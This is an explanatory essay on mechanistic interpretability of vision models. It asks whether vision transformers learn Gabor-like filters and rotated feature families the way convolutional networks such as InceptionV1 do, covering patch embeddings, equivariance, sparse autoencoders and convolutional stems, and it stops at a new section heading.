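# Do vision transformers and multimodal models learn Gabor-like filters and rotated feature families?

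## Gabor filters, rotated feature families and what a vision transformer changes

In the first layer of a convolutional network, each unit applies the same small window of weights at every position of the image. When the network is trained to classify photographs, most of these units respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge or set of stripes at a particular angle. The weights of the edge units resemble Gabor filters, functions that neuroscientists also use to describe cells in the primary visual cortex. A few layers deeper, units tend to come in sets whose members detect the same pattern, such as a curve, at different rotations.

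Most of the detailed evidence for this structure comes from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. CLIP-style encoders, which are trained to match images with their accompanying text, are often ViTs too, and multimodal language models commonly take in images through such an encoder. ViTs have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they may not learn the same filters and rotated sets.

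The question matters in practice because this kind of analysis is slow. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected their study of one set of ten units in one network to take a week, and it took months. If other networks contain the same units, that work carries over to them; otherwise much of it must be redone for each new architecture. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used the name universality for the optimistic hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They labelled it speculative, and compared their three claims about neural networks with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Researchers are still testing the hypothesis. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a few hundred shared features per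 pair of large vision models are enough to achieve 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy.

### The Gabor function

A Gabor filter is a sinusoidal grating under a Gaussian envelope, in other words a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its border. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, start from one such filter and obtain all the others by moving, turning and stretching it. Written out in full, the function is

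ψ(x, y) = A · exp(−u²/2σ₁² − v²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πfu + φ)

with

u = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

v = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The exponential is the envelope and the cosine is the grating. The amplitude A sets the strength of the filter, and the point (x₀, y₀) is its centre. The angle θ rotates the filter. A filter with θ = 0 has vertical stripes and responds to vertical edges. The coordinate u measures distance across the stripes, and v measures distance along them. The widths σ₁ and σ₂ set how far the envelope extends in these two directions. The frequency f is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel.

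The remaining parameter, the phase φ, shifts the stripes under the envelope, which changes the kind of contour the filter responds to. At φ = 0, the filter has a bright stripe in the centre and a dark one on either side. It is even and responds best to a line. At φ = 90°, one side of the centre is bright and the other dark, so the filter is odd and suited to an edge. An even filter looks the same after a 180° rotation, so its orientations run only from 0° to 180°. The same rotation swaps the bright and dark sides of an odd filter, so its orientations cover the full 360°.

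A unit with these weights multiplies each pixel's brightness by the value of ψ at that point and adds up the products. Its response changes as an edge in the image rotates. This dependence on angle is called orientation tuning, and a plot of the response against the angle is called a tuning curve.

Learned filters match the Gabor formula only approximately. Bertoni and colleagues trained a network with eleven convolutional layers on greyscale versions of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, then fitted the Gabor function to the 64 filters in its oriented layer, each 7 by 7 pixels. For the 48 filters that fitted best, the mean correlation between filter and fit was 92.61%. Some of the learned filters had more complicated shapes. The design also favoured oriented filters, because the network had an extra layer in front, modelled on the relay station between eye and cortex. Without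 that layer, blob-like filters appeared among the oriented ones. The angles of the 48 best-fitting filters were spaced quite evenly, over the full circle for the odd filters and over half of it for the even ones.

### Equivariance, invariance and feature families

A feature family is a set of units that detect the same pattern under different transformations, for example one curve at ten rotations. The mathematical idea behind it is equivariance. Let x be an image, g a transformation of the image such as a rotation, and f the map from the image to the activations of some layer. Then f is equivariant if

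f(gx) = g′f(x)

where g′ is a transformation of the activations that corresponds to g. Transforming the image then changes the representation in a predictable way. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing, so that f(gx) = f(x) and the representation stays as it was.

The equation constrains a representation only if g′ is simple and the same for every image. If g′ could be any function, every representation that maps different images to different activations would count as equivariant, because g′ could decode the image from the activations, rotate it and encode it again.

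The standard example of equivariance is translation in a convolutional network. When the image shifts by some number of pixels, the grid of activations shifts with it, though the match is not exact at the borders or in layers that skip positions. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies the same definition to a family of ten curve detectors. At a given point in the image, f(x) is a list of ten numbers, one for each detector. If the detectors were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36° about that point would move every number one place along the list, and g′ would be a cyclic shift of the units. According to the paper, real curve detectors satisfy this approximately.

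They also point out that a network can be equivariant without any such copies. For example, suppose one unit measures how steeply brightness changes from left to right and another measures how steeply it changes from top to bottom. Their two values form a vector, and rotating the image by any angle turns the vector by the same angle, which multiplies the pair by a 2 × 2 rotation matrix. With suitable round filters this relation is exact, even though there are no units for the angles in between.

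### The families in InceptionV1

Researchers have studied such families most closely in InceptionV1, a convolutional model from 2014 that classifies the photographs of ImageNet (about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories). Its best-studied family consists of ten curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels.

Cammarata and colleagues tested whether the ten detectors are rotated versions of one feature. They took photographs that strongly activated one detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each detector's response was bell-shaped and centred on its own angle, and as one detector stopped firing the next began. The team then drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour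 and brightness made little difference. For one detector, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His labels separated cleanly by activation strength, with clear curves at the top and curves more than 45° from the detector's preferred angle among the images that inhibited it.

The artificial curves also exposed weaknesses. Tiny changes in angle or radius sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations, so the tuning is less smooth than the bell shapes suggest. When the family's responses are plotted around a circle, there are two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because the layer also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different angles and cover some of the missing orientations. The claim that the family spans every angle is therefore approximately true.

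In other families, how far a pattern turns before it repeats depends on its symmetry. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors repeat every 180°, as do edge detectors that ignore which side is darker. Hatched textures repeat every 90°. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, need the full 360° because half a turn swaps the two sides. This pattern occurs where a sharply focused object stands in front of an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these detectors in the layer before the curve detectors. Many units in the following layer respond to the boundary whichever side the detail is on, so the distinction largely disappears there.

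A colour-contrast unit responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, and units in the family vary in both hue and orientation. These two dimensions are linked, because moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel swaps the sides, as does turning the unit by 180°. In the notation of Olah and colleagues, (hue + 180°, orientation) is the same unit as (hue, orientation + 180°).

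Rotation is most prominent in the early layers. Towards the middle of the network, Olah and colleagues find fewer rotated sets and more mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right. An obvious reason is that dogs in photographs face left about as often as right but seldom appear upside down.

Some evidence suggests that these families also occur outside InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports the same kind of detector in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always at 29 to 33% of the network's depth, with each network's detectors covering the full circle of orientations. But these networks are all convolutional, meaning that each applies the same weights at every position in the image, so we cannot tell from their agreement how much of the structure depends on convolution.

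### Circuits whose weights rotate

Units form circuits through the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues report that in InceptionV1, when the units of a family are rotated copies of one another, their connections are often rotated copies too.

The high-low frequency detectors are the simplest case. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces their strongest incoming weights to two groups of units in the layer below, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, both largely regardless of angle. The same two groups feed every detector in the family, but the spatial layout of the weights differs. A detector with fine texture on its left has positive weights from the fine-texture group on the left and negative ones on the right. The signs are reversed for the coarse-texture group. In the next detector in the family, this whole arrangement is rotated. The paper checks the grouping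 with a matrix factorisation, which separates the weights into a high-frequency and a low-frequency component, and finds the same two components in three other networks.

The reverse construction combines oriented units into units without an orientation. A unit detects small circles if, at every point around its centre, it gives more weight to early line-like detectors for edges perpendicular to the radius. If it gives more weight to detectors for edges parallel to the radius, it detects diverging lines. In both cases, the orientation given the most weight rotates with position around the centre, so the unit responds equally to all rotations of the image.

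When both layers contain oriented families, the relative angle is what counts. Olah and colleagues show this with four curve detectors, 90° apart, and four corresponding detectors in the layer before. Each later detector receives positive weights from the earlier one at the same orientation and negative weights from the one facing the opposite way. The positive weights lie along the curve itself, and this spatial pattern rotates from one detector to the next. The general rule is

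W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b and T is a transformation such as a rotation. Two pairs of units in the same relation to each other have the same weight between them. A convolutional network obeys the rule for translations by construction, because it uses one set of weights at all positions. Nothing in its architecture imposes the rule for rotations, and training has to produce it.

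It is less certain how closely the network follows the rule. Olah and colleagues say they chose the four curve detectors because their weights were clean and their spacing even. They also note that some families are missing a rotated member, that some sets of transformations have a looser structure than a mathematical group, and that a unit may be wired a little differently from others in its family. They found the families by looking through units one at a time, and their article doesn't report how much of the network's wiring is symmetric.

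In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) checked their account of the curve circuit by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. The resulting curve units approximated those in InceptionV1 over a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to produce this tuning, at least for the drawn curves used in the comparison.

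Olah and colleagues also tried building rotational symmetry into a network. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, forcing half of its units to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be unaffected by rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found counterparts to several naturally occurring families: curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors of sharp protruding curves, and detectors of fur parting in a given direction. They regard this as a successful prediction, and it does suggest that the patterns are useful for ImageNet photographs. It cannot show that families arise by themselves, because the architecture supplied the rotated copies and training determined only which features were copied. They describe the model's test accuracy as "abysmal", though they had made no effort to tune it.

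### How a vision transformer processes an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies a standard transformer, the architecture of large language models, to images with as few changes as possible. The steps below use the numbers for one version, ViT-Base, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and images of 224 by 224 pixels.

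The model cuts the image into a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 non-overlapping patches. Each patch is 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix E to produce a vector called the token, which also has 768 entries in ViT-Base. This map from pixels to token is called the patch embedding. Each column of E contains one weight for every pixel and colour of the patch, so researchers can display it as a small picture and compare it with a Gabor filter.

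A token does not yet carry any information about where its patch was, so the model adds to it a learned vector, called a position embedding, for its place in the grid. At the start of training, these vectors contain no information about the image's two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and rows and columns were recognisable in the similarities. The model also adds an extra token that corresponds to no patch and whose final state represents the whole image.

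The tokens then pass through twelve blocks, each with two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token the model computes three vectors by linear maps, called query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the second contributes to the first:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q and K contain all the queries and keys, and d is the length of each query or key vector. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The model uses these weights to average the value vectors, so each token receives a mixture of information from all the others. Each block of ViT-Base does this twelve times in parallel, with separate maps, in units called attention heads.

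The second part of a block is a two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 entries to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768 entries.

Neither part replaces the token. Each adds its output to the vector that was already there:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

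The function norm rescales the vector before each part takes it as input. The running vector z for each token is called the residual stream, a term that Bau Lab, in course material on transformers, traces to Anthropic's post *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An oriented feature in a ViT could be in the patch embedding, in the hidden units of an MLP, or in some direction of the residual stream.

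The ViT needed more training data than its convolutional competitors. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on ImageNet without strong regularisation, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of convolutional networks of comparable size. When they trained it on 14 to 300 million images, it matched or exceeded those networks. They attribute the lower accuracy on ImageNet to missing inductive biases, which are assumptions about images built into the architecture. A ViT has to make up for these by learning from examples.

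### Which weights a vision transformer shares

A ViT applies one matrix E to all patches, which is a convolution with a window 16 pixels wide and a stride of 16 pixels. The common description of the ViT as a network without convolutions therefore overstates the difference. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that cutting the image into patches injects knowledge of its two-dimensional structure, and that the MLPs are local and treat every position alike. The query, key and value maps are also the same for all tokens. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) likewise says that patches build in locality, the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, at the first step. Some position embeddings favour locality too, because smooth functions of position give neighbouring tokens similar vectors.

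The ViT does not share weights within a patch. If an image moves 16 pixels to the right, each patch contains what its left-hand neighbour contained before, so the patch embeddings move one place along the grid, except at the borders. If the image moves three pixels, the same edge falls on different pixels of its patch, and different weights of E multiply those pixels. The architecture does not tie these weights to the previous ones. To detect a vertical edge equally well near the left and right sides of a patch, the embedding therefore needs either two filters or a combination of several.

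Within a single patch, the first layer of a ViT resembles a fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel. Olah and colleagues remark that fully connected networks trained on images repeatedly learn Gabor filters at different positions, orientations and scales. Convolution removes the need for copies at different positions, but the network must still learn the rotated ones. A ViT should therefore need translated copies within the patch but not across patches, and a family in its first layer may vary in position as well as in angle.

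The architectures also differ in their later layers. A convolutional unit combines inputs from a small neighbourhood, with a fixed weight for each relative position, and a curve detector's weights can be arranged in the shape of a curve. In a ViT, information moves between patches only through attention, whose weights depend on the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which attention heads gather information and found that, in the lowest layers, some heads already spanned most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch. They suggest that the local heads may do a job similar to that of early convolutional layers. A ViT can thus combine neighbouring edges into a curve, but the weights that do this don't necessarily form a small picture that can be inspected for rotation.

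Neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers have rotation built in. If rotated families appear in both, the convolutional network's sliding window cannot be their only cause.

### Choosing the units to study

Researchers could study single neurons in InceptionV1 because each neuron's activation passes separately through a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero. This gives the axes of the activation space a meaning that other directions lack, which makes them a privileged basis. The hidden units of a ViT's MLPs also form a privileged basis, but the residual stream lacks one because the blocks read from it and write to it almost entirely by linear maps. A review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explains that one could rotate all the residual stream's vectors and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate without changing the model's behaviour.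 A coordinate of the residual stream should therefore be no more likely than a random direction to represent a vertical edge.

However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that coordinates in real transformers do carry special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each dimension. The researchers ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors as causes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models with Adam, so the coordinates of a ViT may be partly meaningful as well. But this is too weak a reason to interpret them individually, like the neurons of InceptionV1, because a search of single coordinates could miss a feature spread across many of them.

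A second difficulty, which affects even networks with a privileged basis, is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address both problems by learning a new set of units. An SAE approximates each activation vector x as

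x ≈ b + Σᵢ cᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the cᵢ(x) are coefficients, most of them zero for any given image. In the standard version the coefficients come from a linear map followed by the function that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and a constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Each dictionary entry, an SAE feature, then takes the place of a neuron.

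Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the family described above. Using dictionaries two to eight times the size of their input, she found features that matched the known curve neurons and others that responded to curves at several of the missing angles. Some of the gaps in the family therefore came from looking at neurons. A double curve detector also split into three features, one for each of its two curves and a third that still responded to both. As she raised the penalty, the third became weaker and the other two stronger, so the features found depend partly on the autoencoder's settings. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples without a systematic count.

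The choice of training images matters in a similar way. *IRIS* (2026), a study of orientation tuning in vision transformers, counts orientation-selective SAE features rather than raw coordinates, on the grounds that raw coordinates mix orientation with other attributes. Because natural photographs contain some orientations more often than others, *IRIS* rotated every training image by a random angle, which keeps that bias out of the dictionary. The rotation may also encourage the dictionary to cover the angles more evenly than upright images would, which matters when an even spread of features is itself the finding.

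### Four separate claims

The claim that a vision transformer has "the same" oriented features as a convolutional network can mean four different things, and each requires its own evidence.

1. Oriented filters exist. Some units respond to an edge or grating much more strongly at one angle than at others. A fit to the Gabor function or a tuning curve can establish this for a single unit, and the result depends on how many units the researchers examined and how they selected them.

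2. The filters form families. Units with otherwise similar tuning cover the range of angles. A network could have many oriented filters and fail here, for instance if nearly all of them were horizontal or vertical, or if the horizontal ones detected fine stripes and the diagonal ones broad edges.

3. The connecting weights rotate. Turning from one member of a family to the next also turns the pattern of weights that feeds it. Tuning curves cannot settle this, because ten detectors could respond alike and still each have a different construction. It takes an analysis of the weights, which in a ViT includes the attention that carries information from patch to patch.

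4. The representation as a whole is equivariant. One simple transformation g′ predicts, for any image, how all the activations of a layer change when the image rotates. The two-unit arrow satisfies this without a family of rotated units. In the other direction, a network with orderly families in its early layers can have a final output that changes unpredictably when a photograph is turned on its side, particularly if training showed it mostly upright scenes.

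InceptionV1's early layers provide strong evidence for the first two claims, and selected examples from the network support the third. The ten curve detectors are an approximate instance of the fourth, but only within one layer, so the rest of the network's representation remains untested.

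## The patch embedding: are its filters Gabor-like?

The patch embedding is the easiest part of a vision transformer to compare with a convolutional network, because researchers can display each column of its matrix E as a small picture and look for stripes. Interpreting these pictures is harder, partly because the best-known ones show mixtures of filters and a ViT can compute the same function with quite different filters.

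### What the layer has to preserve

The name of a ViT gives its size and its patch width, so ViT-B/16 is the Base model with patches 16 pixels wide. A patch P pixels wide contains 3P² numbers, which the embedding turns into a token with D entries. If D is smaller than 3P², some patterns of pixels must produce a zero in every entry, so the later layers receive no information about them.

| Model | Numbers in a patch | Entries in a token | Independent patterns lost, at minimum |
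|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 588 | 1,024 | 0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-L/32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| ViT-S/16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |

In ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the patch embedding can keep enough information for later layers to recover every pixel, so it does not have to select useful patterns. In ViT-B/16, each of the 768 filters could even respond to just one color channel of one pixel.

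The patch embedding in ViT-B/32 has four times as many inputs as outputs, so it must discard information. It loses less than that ratio implies, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values and the network can drop the finest detail first. But it still can't keep everything, and filters that capture common patterns are a good way to limit the loss. Regular-looking filters in a model with 32-pixel patches are therefore weak evidence about models with 16-pixel patches.

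### The filter figure in the original paper

The best-known picture of these weights, published by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, comes from ViT-L/32, a model with large patches. The caption calls the images filters, but the text identifies them as the top principal components of the filters. Principal component analysis finds patterns at right angles to one another in a set of images and orders them by how much of the set's variation each accounts for. Each component is a mixture of all 1,024 filters, so no single filter, or column of E, has to look like any of the components. The paper describes the components as plausible basis functions for the fine structure within a patch, but does not call them Gabor filters.

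Statistics alone would lead one to expect smooth stripes at several angles among such components. Take the principal components of the image patches themselves. In photographs, the covariance of two pixels p and q depends mainly on the displacement between them:

C(p, q) = c(p − q)

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the patterns that C only rescales. Let v(q) = exp(ik·q) be a wave, where the vector k sets the direction and spacing of its stripes. If the patch wraps around at its edges, then

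Σ_q c(p − q) exp(ik·q) = [Σ_d c(d) exp(−ik·d)] · exp(ik·p)

The bracket does not depend on the position p, so the wave is an eigenvector. Its real and imaginary parts are cosine and sine gratings that fill the patch. The result is approximate because patches have borders. The bracket gives the variance at that frequency. Photographs vary most at coarse scales, so the eigenvectors, ordered by decreasing variance, run from uniform brightness through broad stripes to finer ones.

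The filters tend to take on these statistics. For a single patch, the gradient of the loss with respect to E is the patch multiplied by an error signal from its token. With plain gradient descent, each filter is therefore its random starting values plus a weighted sum of training patches.

The same algebra explains why the figure cannot establish that the filters are localised Gabor filters. If a bank consisted of perfect Gabor filters, each repeated at every offset within the patch, its covariance would again depend only on displacement. Its principal components would therefore be gratings that fill the patch, without the Gaussian envelopes. A bank in which every filter is a random mixture of full-width gratings, with the same power at each frequency, would have the same principal components even though it contains no Gabor filters.

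The figure does show that training changed the layer, because the weights of an untrained embedding are independent random numbers and its leading components would look like noise. The training method also affects which frequencies come first. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström and colleagues (2025) displayed the leading 16 components for two training methods: DeiT III, which uses labelled images, and DINOv2, which uses no labels. They found more high-frequency patterns with DINOv2 and clearer patterns with DeiT III. They made this comparison by eye, on networks with 90° rotations and mirror images built into the layers, but they say that ordinary networks trained in the two ways also look different.

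### Why single filters can look arbitrary

Displaying the columns of E one at a time avoids the problem with principal components but runs into another. The residual stream has no privileged basis, and the embedding writes directly into it. Let x be the pixels of a patch, written as a row, and let W be any later linear map that reads the token xE. Choose an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that RRᵀ is the identity. Replace E by ER and W by RᵀW. Then

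(xER)(RᵀW) = xEW

and the later map receives exactly what it received before. If all other weights that write to the residual stream change in the same way as E, including the position embeddings, and all weights that read from it change like W, the network computes the same function. Yet every filter in the patch embedding is different.

Suppose a patch has only two pixels, and one filter adds them while the other subtracts them. The second filter is the smallest possible edge detector. Rotating the token's axes by 45° turns these filters into one that responds only to the left pixel and one that responds only to the right, apart from scale and sign. This removes the edge detector without changing the network's behaviour. In a model such as ViT-B/16, a random rotation R makes each new filter a sum of all 768 old ones with small random weights, so a set of perfect Gabor filters would turn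 into something close to textured noise.

LayerNorm, the usual normalisation step before each part of a block, restricts R slightly. It subtracts the average of a token's entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so R must keep that direction fixed. This reduces the number of free parameters in a 768-dimensional rotation only from 294,528 to 293,761. LayerNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, but the next linear map can absorb the gains.

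The restriction is more serious in CLIP's vision transformer. The model normalises its tokens once more before the first block, and the result goes straight into the residual stream, so no single linear map can absorb the gains. If the gains differ from entry to entry, a rotation before them no longer corresponds to a rotation after them. Individual filters may therefore be more meaningful in CLIP than in the original ViT, depending on how unequal CLIP's gains are.

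Training can also favour certain axes even when the finished network does not depend on them. Adam can cause this because it sets a separate step size for each weight, which ties training to the coordinates. Plain gradient descent would not, because rotating the starting weights rotates the result equally, and typical random starting weights favour no direction. Vision transformers depend on optimisers like Adam. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) found that vision transformers with the standard patch embedding lost up to 10 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy when trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam.

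Gabor-like columns in a trained embedding would be informative, because almost any rotation would have destroyed the resemblance. Noisy-looking columns would be much less informative, because the product EW may contain clean edge filters even when E does not. This product describes how a later map weights the pixels, and it is the same for every R.

### Copies of a filter within one patch

The patch embedding does not slide its filters within a patch, so it can respond to an edge at a given offset only if those filters cover that offset.

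If a filter's envelope covers about a quarter of the patch's width, a 4 × 4 grid of 16 positions covers a 16 × 16-pixel patch. At each position, one even and one odd filter can handle small shifts, because weighted sums of the two produce every phase in between. By this rough count, a patch embedding needs 16 × 2 × 8 = 256 filters to cover eight orientations at a single stripe width, while a convolutional layer would need 16.

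The patch also has 256 pixels, so at most 256 brightness filters can be linearly independent. If the filters in this bank are independent, any brightness filter with a different stripe width is a weighted sum of them, and a later layer can compute it without a separate column in E. The embedding therefore does not need a complete set of Gabor filters at every scale. The first layers of fully connected networks and of the attention-free MLP-Mixer also lack a window that slides in small steps.

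No single filter covers all of an edge that crosses a patch border, so later blocks have to join the pieces. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in a ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP combine lines at different angles into curve detectors.

Position also complicates the search for rotated families. Rotating a patch by 90° about its centre moves an edge filter from the top left to the top right and changes its angle. Finding a family therefore requires matching filters by both position and orientation.

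*Quick ViTs* tests whether such sets are useful. In one version of the model, Nordström and colleagues constrained the patch embedding and the first half of the blocks so that rotating a patch by 90° or mirroring it rearranges the embedding's outputs predictably. When they removed the constraint from the patch embedding alone, the Base model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.4%. This is only slight evidence in favour of rotated copies, because the difference is small and the following layers were designed for inputs with exactly this symmetry.

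### Fitting Gabor functions to the filters

Bertoni and colleagues used least squares to fit Gabor functions to filters in a convolutional network, and the same method could be used on a patch embedding. Their mean correlation of 92.61%, which excludes the 16 worst-fitting filters, means the Gabor function accounts for about 86% of the variation in a filter. Each filter has only 49 weights, and the Gabor function has eight adjustable parameters. A filter for a 16-pixel patch has 256 weights per colour, so the same correlation would be much harder to reach by chance.

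A sound test on a ViT would fit a Gabor function to every column of E and report all the fits. It would do the same for an untrained embedding, because a function with eight parameters can match some of the variation even in noise. It would also fit copies of the trained embedding multiplied by random matrices R that are compatible with LayerNorm. These copies belong to networks with identical behaviour, and they share the smoothness that comes from image statistics. The individual filters have a Gabor shape only if the actual columns fit clearly better than the rotated ones. Fitting a plain grating as well would show whether the Gabor function's envelope improves the fit.

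The hidden units of the first block's MLP form a privileged basis, so they are a better target than the columns. Multiplying E by the MLP's input weights, with LayerNorm's gains included, gives the filter that each unit applies directly to the token's own patch. This product does not depend on R, but it omits whatever attention has added to the token before the MLP.

A brief literature search found no quantitative fit of this kind for the patch embedding of any ViT. The search covered CLIP, DINO (which trains without labels), masked autoencoders (MAE, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches), and models trained with labels. It also found no images of the filters for CLIP or MAE.

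The clearest published look at individual filters is a programming tutorial, *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* by Gosthipaty and Paul (2022). It displays the first 128 of the 768 patch-embedding filters of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k (14 million labelled images) and then on ImageNet. Gosthipaty and Paul report a "stark similarity" to the kernels of convolutional networks. If they are right, training favoured particular axes in this model. But they judged the similarity by eye, and their code rescales each filter's weights separately to the full range from 0 to 1, so a filter with almost no effect on the token looks as vivid as a strong one.

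Some vision transformers have Gabor filters built in, so they don't show whether training would produce such filters. *FViT* (2024), for example, lets training adjust the wavelength, angle and phase of its filters, but they stay Gabor functions whatever values these parameters take.

### Random embeddings

In 2021, Chen, Xie and He found in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that a ViT can learn good representations without learning the patch embedding. They trained models with MoCo v3, a method that uses no labels and makes the representations of two crops of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. Training was unstable, with gradient spikes that appeared first in the patch embedding and reached the last layers tens of steps later. They therefore froze E at its random starting values.

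With a linear classifier trained on the finished representation, freezing the embedding raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy by 1.7 points, to 73.4%, at the highest of three learning rates, and by 0.4 and 0.6 points at the lower ones. Freezing also raised accuracy with three other label-free methods, by 0.8 points for SimCLR, 1.3 for BYOL and 0.6 for SwAV. Trained for longer, ViT-B/16 reached 76.5% with a random embedding.

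Their explanation is that a random matrix of this size preserves the information in the patch. Freezing a layer only narrows the range of networks that training can reach, so they attribute the gain to easier optimisation. They also doubt that the patch embedding is the root cause of the instability, which they think involves all layers.

A network with a frozen embedding can still have oriented filters one step later. If E is invertible, then for any desired filter g, some weights w satisfy Ew = g, and the next linear map can learn w. How easily it learns them depends on the matrix sizes in the table above. With random Gaussian weights, the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions of a 768 × 768 matrix is typically in the thousands, so the embedding leaves some pixel patterns very weak. For the 588 × 1,024 matrix of ViT-L/14, the ratio is about 7, so no pattern is hard to recover.

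Preserving every pixel cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues used the same method for ViT-S/16, which still reached 72.5% even though its random embedding discards at least half of the possible patterns. The redundancy of photographs probably helps, since a random projection to 384 numbers can keep most of what distinguishes one natural patch from another.

However, *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) repeated MoCo v3 with ViT-Tiny and obtained higher accuracy with a learned embedding. The paper says instability is not the main problem for such small networks. Information loss may also contribute, because ViT-Tiny's tokens usually have only 192 entries.

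When comparing filters across models, the random embedding in the released MoCo v3 weights can serve as a baseline for a Gabor fit, but it is not evidence of what ViTs learn. The embedding may also change in later versions of the model. For instance, *A Study on Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Problems in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2024) starts from these weights and trains the embedding while adapting the model to medical images.

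### Convolutional stems

Xiao and colleagues replaced the patch embedding with what they called a convolutional stem. It has four to six stacked convolutions, each 3 pixels wide and followed by a nonlinear function, and then a linear map to the token. They removed one transformer block to keep computation equal. Because the stem's windows overlap and move in small steps, it does not need a separate copy of a filter for every offset within a patch.

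After 400 passes through ImageNet, the Base model's error was 17.0% with the convolutional stem and 17.9% without it. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the errors were 15.1% and 16.4%, so more data did not remove the advantage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that the advantage of a convolutional front end vanished in larger models, but their front end was far deeper, with about 40 convolutional layers. The stem also nearly closed the gap between training with AdamW and training with stochastic gradient descent.

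Xiao and colleagues then tried intermediate designs, in which a few convolutions came before a patch layer 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. They trained each for a short run of 50 passes:

| First layers | Error with AdamW |
|---|---|
| Convolutions only | 24.0% |
| Convolutions, then 2-pixel patches | 24.3% |
| Convolutions, then 4-pixel patches | 24.3% |
| Convolutions, then 8-pixel patches | 25.1% |
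| Convolutions, then 16-pixel patches | 26.2% |
| Standard 16-pixel patch embedding | 27.7% |

The broad trend is consistent with the idea that learning translated copies is demanding, since a larger patch has more offsets to cover. But the designs also differ in channel count and convolution resolution, and we cannot tell from accuracy what the filters look like.

*Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) explains the benefit of a convolutional stem without appealing to filter shapes. It credits the combination of a rescaling step and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) with stabilising training and making the tokens more diverse. But when Xiao and colleagues added normalisation and ReLU directly after the standard patch embedding, the error hardly changed, from 23.2% to 23.3%. The two operations therefore do not help by themselves, although they may still matter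 between convolutions.

These results are compatible with those on random embeddings. A random embedding can pass on enough information for later layers to build oriented filters, and a convolutional stem adds nonlinear steps and shared weights that make supervised training easier. Both results can hold even if the columns of a standard patch embedding are not Gabor filters.

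## Orientation tuning through the depth of a vision transformer

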